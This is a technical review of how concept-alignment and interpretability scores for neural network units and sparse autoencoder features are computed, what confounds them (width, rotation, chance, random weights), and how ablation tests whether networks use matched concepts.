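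Fong and Vedaldi also compute IoU differently from Network Dissection, summing only over images that contain the concept. A combination can therefore fire on half of all other photographs without lowering its score. The classification test avoids both problems, and combinations still do better on it for most concepts, so it is the better evidence that the information is distributed.

Even so, a combination of channels can outperform the best single channel when the concept has a channel of its own. If a layer has a wheel channel that also responds to plates, adding a second channel with a negative weight can cancel those false alarms. The size of the gain and the number of channels it requires are therefore more informative than whether there is a gain. In the classification test, most categories of concept needed about 50 channels before accuracy levelled off, which is hard to explain as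 a correction to one good detector.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each channel was the best one for a concept. In the tracing test, about 15% of conv1 channels were the best for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable in conv1, because there are more than ten concepts for every channel. A shared channel can still be readable. One conv5 channel was the best for "sheep", "horse" and "cow", and its maps show that it responds to the torsos of farm animals.

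Single-channel and combination accounts of a layer are compatible. In conv5, a channel's own IoU correlated significantly with its weight in the combination for 82% of the concepts (with negative weights counted as zero). Ranking channels by alignment score therefore gives a fair idea of which ones help encode a concept, even when none of them is a good detector.

### Leaks in layers trained on concepts

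Where each unit has a known job, one can ask whether it carries anything else. The supervised bottlenecks of Losch and colleagues are layers of this kind. Suppose that a unit trained on "wheel" outputs these values:

| | Red vehicle | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel visible | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No wheel visible | 0.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit detects wheels without error. But its exact value also reveals whether the vehicle is red, and later layers can use that information. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) points out that concept accuracy, the usual measure of how well learned concepts match their labels, cannot detect it.

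The Concept Alignment Score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), extends concept accuracy to concepts represented by several numbers each. For one concept, it sorts the test images into clusters by their representation of that concept and measures how uniform the labels are within each cluster:

homogeneity = 1 − H(label | cluster) / H(label)

where H is entropy. If half of the images show a wheel and each of two equal clusters is 90% pure, the homogeneity is 1 − 0.47 / 1 = 0.53. The score averages this over all concepts and over numbers of clusters from two up to the number of images.

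The leaky wheel unit gets a perfect score. Two clusters separate 0.9 and 0.8 from 0.2 and 0, and if they are divided further, each cluster still has only one wheel label. The score falls only if the leaked colour is so prominent that images cluster by colour before they cluster by wheels. The score therefore mainly detects concepts that the layer represents badly. It is also somewhat inflated, because with as many clusters as images, every cluster has a single label whatever the representation.

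In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores for the leaks themselves. The oracle impurity score first measures how well each concept's representation predicts the label of every concept, using AUC. It then does the same with the true labels as input, because some concepts predict each other in the world: an image with a wheel usually shows a vehicle. With A as the k × k table for the learned representations and B as the table for the true labels,

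oracle impurity = (2/k) · √( Σ_ij (A_ij − B_ij)² )

Suppose "wheel" and "red" are independent. The true wheel label predicts "red" with an AUC of 0.5, which is chance. The leaky unit predicts it with an AUC of 1 if the classifier is flexible enough. If no other AUCs differ between the units and the true labels, the score is (2/2) · 0.5 = 0.5. Because the formula squares the differences, a unit that predicts its own concept badly also raises the score, even if nothing has leaked.

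This score measures one representation at a time, so it misses a leak split between several. For example, the wheel unit and the window unit might each have a small offset, positive or negative, and the vehicle might be red exactly when the signs agree. Neither unit alone carries any information about "red", but together they determine it.

The niche impurity score detects such cases. For each concept, the niche contains all units whose correlation with the concept exceeds a cut-off β. The score is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the concept from the units outside the niche, averaged over all concepts and over β from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means the outside units hold no information about the concepts, and 1 means they are sufficient to predict them. In the example, the wheel and window units lie outside the niche for "red", but a classifier can still predict the colour from them.

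A weak detector can look like leakage here too. If a unit's correlation with its own concept is only 0.7, the unit falls outside the niche for every higher β. If that unit predicts the concept with an AUC of 0.95 and the other units carry no information about the concept, the concept still scores 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.95 = 0.64. Both impurity scores are therefore easier to interpret alongside each unit's accuracy on its own concept.

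### What would change if the concept changed

All the scores so far rely on correlations in the data. If nearly every bus in a dataset is red, a bus detector and a detector of red vehicles give almost the same values, and a regressor may attribute a unit to either concept. Changing a bus's color to green would distinguish the two detectors, because only the bus detector would still respond.

Marconato and colleagues define disentanglement by such interventions. Let G₁, …, G_n be the properties that generate an image, and M_j a unit. The notation do(G_i = g) means that somebody sets property i to g regardless of what usually goes with it. For each pair of property and unit, they compute

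E over g of the maximum over g′ of d( p(M_j | do(G_i = g)), p(M_j | do(G_i = g, all others = g′)) )

where d measures the difference between two distributions. The value is 0 if fixing G_i completely shields the unit from changes in the other properties. A layer is disentangled if every unit has some property for which the value is 0.

For example, let a unit's activation be 0.9 · wheel + 0.1 · red, where both properties are 0 or 1, independent and equally common, and let d be the difference between averages. With the wheel fixed, setting the colour changes the average activation by 0.05. With the colour fixed, setting the wheel changes it by 0.45. The unit depends mostly on the wheel, but the 0.05 means that the layer is not disentangled. Marconato and colleagues show that leakage can be described as a lack of disentanglement in this sense, so one definition covers both leaks and mixed channels.

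Alignment, in their terms, is stricter than disentanglement. Suppose that a unit encodes the number of visible wheels as 0.5 for none, 0.9 for one, 0.1 for two and 0.7 for three. The unit depends on nothing else, so it is perfectly disentangled, and a random forest could decode it. But a person looking at the activation map would not be able to interpret it. Alignment also requires a simple relation between the concept and the unit, such as a higher activation always meaning more of the concept. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the idea with a name transfer game, in which a person tries to apply the names of their own concepts to the machine's variables.

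The definition also makes alignment depend on the person, so the same layer can be aligned for one reader and not for another. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and gibberish to a patient. A score computed with Broden's labels therefore applies to people who think in Broden's categories. Marconato and colleagues also consider concepts that influence one another, for which changing one alone may make no sense.

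Interventions are easy with rendered images of teapots but difficult with photographs of streets, so for most trained networks the definition is more useful as a standard for judging other scores than as a score to compute.

### Scoring a dictionary of features

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* starts from what a complete set of autoencoder features should look like. Features and concepts should match one to one, and few features should be active on each input. This gives five criteria:

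| Criterion | Measured by |
|---|---|
| no redundancy | similarity of the features' decoder directions |
| completeness | how accurately the features reconstruct the layer's activations |
| one concept per feature | how well a written explanation predicts the order of three activations |
| no dead features | how often each feature fires |
| few active features per input | number of active features |

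"Completeness" here means that the features cover all concepts, whereas Eastwood and Williams use it to mean that one unit is enough to capture a concept. Reconstruction measures coverage only indirectly, since it doesn't show which concepts are missing.

The study evaluated over 600 autoencoders for language models. It ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input, and compared the most dominant quarter with the rest. In the explanation test, a language model received a short description of a feature and three text examples, one each with low, medium and high activation. It had to order the examples by activation, which a random guess gets right one time in six.

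The judge ordered 61.8% of the examples correctly for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the others. The difference is small, but 65% of the autoencoders showed it, and it persisted when the researchers allowed longer explanations or compared features that fire equally often. It was absent in two of the seven designs, Gated and JumpReLU. On artificial data with 128 known concepts, which required no language model as judge, 71 of 105 autoencoders showed a significant deficit. JumpReLU showed the clearest deficit on this data, so its good result on real models may come from the settings used rather than the design.

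Dominant features were also more redundant. The study counts two features as near-duplicates if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7, whereas Dreyer and colleagues measured redundancy by comparing the images that activate two units. In the median autoencoder, features in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

One such pair shows why duplicates can go unnoticed. In an autoencoder for the language model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, so both contribute nearly the same thing to the layer. But in the sample they fired 316 and 57 times, and only seven times together, so the layer looks sparse on any one input. Each feature would also pass if tested alone, because its explanation would correctly describe when it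 fires.

An unweighted average across features hides these differences. Weighting features by dominance would correct this for someone who mostly encounters the strongest ones, but a feature with a large share of the activation may not have a large effect on the output.

### One-to-one matches, coverage and compactness

If each of the 256 channels in AlexNet's fifth layer stood for exactly one concept, the layer could cover at most 21% of Broden's list. Fong and Vedaldi use this kind of counting argument to conclude that a network must represent at least some concepts with combinations of channels.

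Combinations of channels can represent many more concepts than single channels can. A layer with 256 channels has 32,640 possible pairs, many times the number of concepts in Broden. But pairs can be ambiguous. Suppose "wheel" is channels 1 and 2, "dog" is channels 3 and 4, "tree" is channels 1 and 3, and "lamp" is channels 2 and 4. A picture of a wheel and a dog activates all four channels, and so does a picture of a tree and a lamp. The network can still work if these concepts rarely appear together, but a person reading the channels one by one cannot tell which two concepts are present.

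Sparse autoencoders use a wider layer so that concepts don't need to share channels. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, some concepts go missing or have to share a feature if the layer has too few features, while features die or duplicate one another if it has too many. Nobody knows the right number for a real network, and it depends on whether "dog" should count as one concept or as a hundred breeds.

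In a subset of 246 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, those that preserved the language model's performance better tended to have features that were harder to explain, with a rank correlation of −0.66. Among the smallest autoencoders, with 4,096 features, the correlation was −0.88. Each group includes autoencoders trained to different levels of sparsity, which probably explains most of the correlation. Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but makes each feature less specific.

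A single number for a layer has to balance these aims, and how it does so is often left implicit. AUiC averages over channels, so deleting every channel with a below-average score would raise AUiC, even if some of those channels were the only ones that responded to their concepts.

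## Can one score compare different networks fairly?

Deleting weak channels can raise a layer's AUiC, so a higher score need not mean that a person can learn more from the layer. The problem gets worse when the layers belong to different networks. Losch and colleagues call AUiC model-agnostic because it can be computed for any architecture or activation function, and Bau and colleagues describe their IoU scores as "comparable across networks". But saying that two models with equal scores are equally inspectable is a much stronger claim than saying that the score can be computed for any model. Two 300-page books, for example, can differ a lot in their number of words if one has large type.

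### The case for a single score

Without an agreed metric, researchers tend to show a few well-chosen activation maps, and readers can't tell whether the other channels look as good. Losch and colleagues argue that the lack of standard metrics holds research back. They also needed a score to choose among the many unsupervised bottlenecks they had trained.

A single score works best for comparing networks that differ in few ways. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet several times from random starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time, so a large difference between two AlexNets is unlikely to be luck. They also tracked one AlexNet during training and saw object and part detectors appear in its last convolutional layer, conv5, after about 10,000 batches of images. The layer, its width, its resolution and the concept list stayed the same, so only the weights can explain the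 change, which isn't true of a difference between AlexNet and ResNet.

A score would also help people choose a network if it predicted how useful the network is for other tasks. Bau and colleagues reused each network's last convolutional layer to recognise human actions, and found that accuracy correlated positively with the number of unique object detectors. But networks trained with labels and networks trained without them form separate clusters in these results, and the difference between the clusters could produce much of the correlation. The most accurate network, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places.

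### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's conv5 to test whether single channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions in activation space. The full rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors without losing any information. Among partial rotations, larger ones removed more unique detectors.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and both networks lost detectors. They also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer by retraining the last three layers, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original channels and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. In some cases a mixture of channels looked as consistent as a real channel. The top images for one mixture clearly showed heads, but it matched heads less well than a single channel did, a difference visible only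 in the IoU over the whole dataset.

A small calculation shows what rotation does to the scores. In the toy street scene, which has two wheel cells and three road cells, let channel W be 1 on wheels and channel R be 1 on the road. The layer has an AUiC of 1 and two unique detectors. A rotation by 45° replaces the channels with

(W − R)/√2 and (W + R)/√2

The first channel still detects wheels perfectly at a threshold just above 0. The second channel has the same value on wheels and road, so its best-matching concept is "road", with an IoU of 0.6 and a contribution to AUiC of 0.50. AUiC falls to 0.75, and the number of unique detectors stays at two. Rotating by 45° the other way turns the first channel into (W + R)/√2 and the second into (R − W)/√2. AUiC is again 0.75, but both channels now match "road" best, so there is only one unique detector. A linear classifier can find wheels and road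 without error in all three versions.

A score that stays the same under rotation cannot measure channel alignment. It would give AlexNet's conv5 the same value before and after the rotation, although the original has five times as many unique detectors. One such score is the accuracy of an unrestricted linear classifier, which measures whether the layer contains the information, regardless of how the channels divide it up. AUiC and the number of unique detectors change under rotation, so they describe a layer together with a particular set of axes. Anyone who uses them to compare two networks therefore has to decide first which units to score.

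The 80% may not come entirely from the loss of special axes. Many convolutional layers apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their channels are zero at many positions, while a mixture of 256 channels rarely is. Rotation therefore also changes the distribution of each unit's activations, which could affect how well its strongest activations trace an object.

### Layers without natural axes

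The ReLU is also a reason to treat channels as the right units. It acts on each channel separately, so rotating a layer before its ReLU changes what the network computes, and the next layer generally can't undo the change. A transformer's main activation vector, the residual stream, has no such step. Each layer reads this vector through weight matrices and adds its own output to it, and those matrices could absorb a rotation, apart from some details of normalization. The axes of the residual stream are therefore arbitrary in the architecture, though training can still give some of them a meaning. As a result, two transformers that compute the same function could have different AUiCs.

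Researchers often score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. The score then depends on the autoencoder as well as the network, because researchers choose how many features the autoencoder has and how many can be active at once. The features also depend on the random starting point of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains several autoencoders on the same activations from different starting points and estimates how often each feature reappears. Some features almost never do, so two people who score the same layer with the same settings will partly be scoring different features.

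Autoencoder features are also hard to compare fairly with channels or plain directions. A plain direction gives a weighted sum, whereas a feature also has a cut-off below which it is zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) considers whether this cut-off gives features an unfair advantage and concludes from a separate test that it does not explain their higher interpretability scores. It also reports that average scores for the small language model Pythia-70M were consistent across autoencoder sizes. But the average score per feature can stay the same even when someone has many times more features to read.

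### Layers with perfect matches

The number of units affects the score even after we choose which units to use. In the invented layers below, every channel either matches one concept perfectly or matches nothing and adds zero to AUiC.

| Layer | Channels | Channels with a match | AUiC | Unique detectors | Concepts found in five random channels (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: half the channels match | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
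| B: layer A without the unmatched channels | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C: ten copies of a "road" channel | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: a wide layer | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.25 |

AUiC is the share of all channels that match a concept, so every unmatched channel lowers it. An unmatched channel leaves the number of unique detectors unchanged, and a matching one raises it if the concept is new. AUiC therefore favours narrow layers, while counting unique detectors favours wide ones. Layer D has the lowest AUiC and by far the most unique detectors.

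Which layer is easier to inspect depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the network has a channel for wheels can search the list of labels and find the right map. For that purpose, the 950 unmatched channels in layer D don't matter, and 50 concepts are better than five. Someone who wants to account for everything a layer passes on would prefer layer B.

The comparison of A and B also depends on whether the rest of the network uses the five unmatched channels, which AUiC doesn't measure. If it uses them, an AUiC of 0.5 correctly reflects that a person cannot read half of the layer. If it ignores them, deleting them doubles the score without making anything easier to understand.

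The same effect complicates the comparison of semantic bottlenecks with the layers they follow. On the Cityscapes classes, the middle layer of PSPNet has an AUiC of about 0.05 over 1,024 channels, for a total of about 51. A bottleneck with 50 channels and an AUiC of 0.6 has a total of 30. Losch and colleagues want fewer channels because that leaves less to interpret. But if a score rises with both a smaller layer and better channels, it helps to know how much each contributes to an improvement.

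### Width, batch normalization and architecture

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 channels. They removed the fully connected layers after it and fed the average of each map directly to the final classifier. Accuracy on Places365 fell by only 0.5 percentage points, but the network had many more detectors and many more unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of the other convolutional layers except the first, and found more unique detectors in those layers too.

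Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it classify scenes. If conv5 has the same number of unique detectors at 768 and 2,048 channels, the number per channel falls by 62%. The experiment changed the layers after conv5 as well as conv5's width, so the extra detectors may not all come from having more channels.

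Another variant, with batch normalization, was slightly more accurate than the standard AlexNet (50.5% against 50.0%) but had significantly fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that standardising the activations makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalization made units less selective and more informative.

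Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of four architectures and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet, which ranked second. Both studies suggest that deeper networks may be more interpretable. ResNet ranked first despite any harm from its use of batch normalization.

But ResNet's last layer is also much wider than AlexNet's. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG came first. The object counts published for the two networks trained on Places show how strongly the result depends on this choice:

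| | AlexNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 256 | 2,048 |
| Channels that detect an object | 32% | 38% |
| Different objects | 40 | 84 |
| Different objects per 100 channels | 15.6 | 4.1 |

ResNet's channels detect about twice as many different objects as AlexNet's, but AlexNet detects almost four times as many per channel. A similar share of channels in each network detects an object. These figures don't separate the effect of depth from that of width, and they give little reason to think that a typical ResNet channel is much easier to interpret.

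Networks also differ in the resolution of their maps. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last maps of a standard ResNet have 7 × 7 cells, while VGG's have 14 × 14. Suppose a wheel covers 32 × 32 pixels, its upper left corner lies 8 pixels inside a cell in both directions, and a channel fires on every cell the wheel touches. On VGG's grid, the channel fires on nine cells of 16 × 16 pixels, for an IoU of 0.44. On ResNet's grid, it fires on four cells of 32 × 32 pixels, for an IoU of 0.25. Interpolation can reduce the difference, but finer maps generally score higher on small objects, even if both networks detect them equally reliably.

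The concept list may also suit some networks better than others. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of many objects. Another possible reason is that many of Broden's object labels come from ADE, a collection of scenes. A clearer case is a network Bau and colleagues examined that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs. It had almost no colour detectors, as expected, because it never receives colour as input.

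Later work did not confirm the ranking, since no model did better than GoogLeNet in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments with people or on their Machine Interpretability Score. This doesn't show that Bau and colleagues counted wrongly, because the two groups measured different things. Bau and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in a layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues measured how predictable units from many layers are on average, without using a concept list.

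### The best of many scores

Because Network Dissection and AUiC keep only each channel's best score out of many, chance pushes their results upwards. An extreme case makes this visible. A channel has random activations on 100 images, and each concept appears in only one image, a different one for each concept. If the image with the concept has the r-th highest activation, a threshold that admits the top r images gives an IoU of 1/r. The average best IoU is then:

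| Concepts on the list | Only the top image counts as firing | Best threshold for each concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The channel has learned nothing, but it scores 0.61 on average when there are 40 concepts and the threshold can be chosen freely. The effect is far smaller for real concepts because they cover many more images or pixels, but it grows as the list gets longer and the concepts get rarer.

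Chance raises some networks' scores more than others. Neighbouring positions in a smooth activation map have similar values, so a network with a few large patches of activation per image effectively provides fewer independent observations than one with many small patches. Its chance scores therefore vary more, and the best of them is higher. Wider layers also produce more false detectors because they have more channels that could pass a cut-off by chance. If no channel had a real match and each had a 2% chance of passing for some concept, a layer with 256 channels would have about five false detectors and one with 2,048 would have about 41.

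Researchers can remove most of this advantage by choosing the concept and threshold on one set of images and computing the score on another, as Doumanoglou and colleagues did for the concept.

### Baselines

Baselines show how much of a score remains when someone removes a possible reason for it:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| shuffled labels | the activations and the sizes of the masks | the method finds matches by chance |
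| random rotation | the information in the layer | the channels are no better than other directions |
| untrained network | the architecture and the images | training is not needed for the matches |

The shuffled-label baseline comes from moving whole masks from one image to another and then repeating the entire procedure, including the choice of concept and threshold. Shuffling single pixels would break the masks into scattered dots, which are much harder to match by chance than a car-shaped area. Whole masks also keep their position, so a channel that always fires at the top of the image will overlap with "sky" even after the shuffle. The baseline therefore includes the overlap that comes from position alone.

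One can't apply AlexNet's rotation result to other networks, because a layer with different redundancy or a different distribution of activations might keep more or fewer of its unique detectors when rotated.

Untrained networks can also score above chance. Zimmermann and colleagues' untrained ResNet-50 did so by responding largely to colour, which is already present in the pixels, so even random weights can pass some of it on.

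It makes sense to subtract the score a method gets on shuffled labels, because that part reflects no real agreement. An untrained network's score can reflect real agreement. If one of its channels responds only to red, a person can read that channel even though training didn't produce it. Subtracting the untrained network's score would measure how much training adds to readability rather than how inspectable the network is. Reporting both numbers avoids confusing the two.

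### Autoencoders on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, when their weights were still random, and with versions whose trained weights were replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

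A language model wrote explanations for 100 features per autoencoder. It then judged whether the words marked in a set of passages activate the feature. Heap and colleagues summarised the answers as an AUC. In the largest model, the curves for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M.

In a control experiment, the trained model ran on input in which every occurrence of a word got a new random vector. Scores fell to about chance, so the judge wasn't approving every explanation. The result also suggests why random weights do so well. A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same initial vector every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bus" even if the network has learned nothing about buses.

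To test this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different words in its top passages. A feature that fires only on "bus" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words for vehicles has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later features were more abstract. In random models, it was mostly lower and did not show this rise. High entropy alone doesn't prove abstraction, because eight unrelated words would also give 3 bits, and the random-vector control had high entropy throughout. But combining entropy with the interpretability score separates trained from random models, which the score can't do alone.

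Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that the average score doesn't show it. They note earlier work in which scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and a study of chess models in which autoencoders found much more structure after training. Language may be an easy case for random networks because single words already carry meaning, whereas a single chess move reveals little about concepts such as a fork.

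There are few published replies. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers think the results are valid but partly due to the scoring procedure. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the entropy results, since a judge that gives full marks for recognising "bus" cannot give a more abstract feature a higher score.

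*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* later repeated the comparison on the language model GPT-2 and again found high interpretability scores with random weights. The random model's features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from another starting point. Checking whether features reappear may therefore help distinguish trained networks from random ones when the interpretability score does not, though a feature can reappear every time and still be impossible to interpret.

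Other units do separate the models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) works with the raw dimensions of transformers and applies the same search for features to trained and untrained versions:

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. Untrained models score above 0.5, which the study attributes to similar words having similar initial vectors. The study used only one random initialisation per model, but the gaps between trained and untrained models are large. These gaps suggest that training gives some meaning to a transformer's raw axes, even though the architecture doesn't single them out.

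Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keeping the language model trained but making part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They compared a fully trained autoencoder with three restricted versions, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One kept a random encoder, one kept a random decoder, and one had to keep its decoder directions close to their random starting values.

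The last version had an average interpretability accuracy of 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the score cannot be used to confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, each direction in that version could turn by up to 37° from its start, which is further than "close" suggests. A turn of that size is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The directions could therefore still learn a good deal, as could the encoder. With a fully random encoder, only about 30% of the features had an accuracy above 0.7, so the interpretability score does fall when the randomness is severe.

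Their test for single concepts shows selection bias more clearly. For each concept, such as the topic of a news article, the test selects the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and a classifier then predicts the concept from that feature alone. At one setting, the trained autoencoder reached an accuracy of 0.70 and the one with the random encoder reached 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. The autoencoder with the random encoder thus kept three quarters of the trained one's margin over guessing, although training never adjusted the directions that determine when its features fire. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since some of the 73,728 will match almost any concept by chance. Random directions in a trained layer also carry information about the text, so some of these matches would probably also appear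 in new data.

### What a fair comparison has to specify

A comparison of two networks is easier to trust if it fixes or reports the following:

- The units, such as channels after the ReLU or autoencoder features, with the training recipe and several random starting points for the latter.
- The number of units, including silent ones. If one layer is wider, counting unique detectors in random samples of equal size from both layers separates variety from width.
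- The concept list, and whether either network learned from the same labels.
- The probing images, with separate sets for choosing labels and computing scores.
- The resolution of the activation maps and of the input.
- The scores of both networks on shuffled labels, and with random weights if the comparison is about what training achieved.
- The distribution of scores over units, and how many units share each concept.

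The distribution can change which model comes first. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports how often its language-model judge ordered text examples correctly, separately for more and less dominant features:

| Type of autoencoder | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Average of all four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% | 61.3% |

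TopK scores higher than Standard ReLU on the plain average but lower on the features that dominate the activations. The differences are small, and the two groups also differ in their training settings, so neither result establishes that one type is better. But reporting only the average would hide the fact that the ranking depends on how the features are weighted.

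## Whether the network uses the concept a channel matches

An alignment score compares a channel's activations with labels but doesn't measure how later layers use the channel, so it can rank networks only by what their channels respond to. Testing whether a channel affects the output requires an intervention, such as setting the channel to zero (an ablation) and checking how the output changes.

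### A perfect grass channel with no effect

Suppose a classifier has three channels that each output 1 for photographs with grass and 0 for all others. It labels a photograph "pasture" if the weighted sum of the channels' outputs exceeds 0.5.

| Removed | IoU with "grass" | Weight | Sum on a grass photograph | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 2 | pasture |
| channel A | 1 | 0 | 2 | pasture |
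| channel B | 1 | 1 | 1 | pasture |
| channel C | 1 | 1 | 1 | pasture |
| channels B and C | 1 | 1 each | 0 | something else |

All three channels get the highest possible alignment score, but the network never uses channel A. It uses B and C, although removing either one leaves the answer unchanged because the other is enough. An ablation can distinguish A from B if it records the sum or removes several channels at once, but not if it removes one channel at a time and records only the answer.

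Freiesleben says that part of a model represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Channel A meets only the first condition, which is the only one that alignment scores test.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units with high class selectivity are more important to a network. They set one unit at a time to zero (in convolutional networks, a whole activation map) and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more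 damage than removing others.

Part of the negative correlation may come from depth. Selectivity rose in later layers while the damage from ablation fell, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked within single layers, they found a negative relationship mainly in early layers and none in later ones. They suggested that studying highly selective units could be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels.

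Measuring overall damage also understates the importance of selective units. If a unit outputs 0 on a photograph, setting it to 0 changes nothing. A unit that fires on only one of 1,000 equally common classes can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network cannot recognise that class without it.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy on each class fell when a unit was removed. Removing a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall drop.

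In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered the accuracy of some class by up to 50 points, and removing any one of more than half the units lowered at least one class by over 10 points. Some of the smaller drops may be noise, because Zhou and colleagues took the largest drop among 365 classes with 200 test images each. If removing a unit turned 4% of a class's answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right by chance, the net change would have a standard deviation of 2 points. The worst class would then fall by about 6 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain drops of 23 or 50 points. The affected classes also make sense, since removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

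Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to the worst-hit class. A unit's best IoU with a labelled concept also predicted damage to the worst-hit class, but less well than class selectivity did. They take this to mean that units aligned with a concept contribute to many classes, as a bed detector would.

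### Removing the units behind one scene

Bau and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by how much each one mattered for recognizing a given scene. They ranked the channels on training images and used other images to measure how much removing channels reduced accuracy, so a channel couldn't rank highly just because of noise in the test. For "ski resort", the four most important channels matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

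| Channels removed | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing gives 50% in the middle column and 0.27% in the last. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the first three balanced accuracies mean it recognised about 63%, 28% and 7% of the ski resorts. The results for other scenes were similar. Removing a scene's 20 most important channels reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

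The three studies mostly agree where they measure the same thing. Removing one selective unit barely changes overall performance but can badly hurt performance on a few classes. The overall figure matters more for shrinking a network, while the effect on the "youth hostel" class matters more for explaining why the network called a photograph a youth hostel.

Bau and colleagues found that channels among the four most important for many scenes match concepts better. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing channels with a higher IoU does less overall damage. Both findings could hold, because a channel can rank in the top four for many scenes even if removing it does little damage to each. The studies also used different networks, so only running both measures on the same network would settle whether the findings conflict.

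### What removing a channel leaves open

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the channel's values. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise two objections to deleting concepts by setting values to zero. First, this may not delete the concept completely, or may affect other concepts. Second, it can produce activations unlike any the network normally encounters, and the network's response to them may be little evidence of how it processes ordinary photographs. The second objection applies more to removing 492 channels than to removing one, since most channels are often zero anyway.

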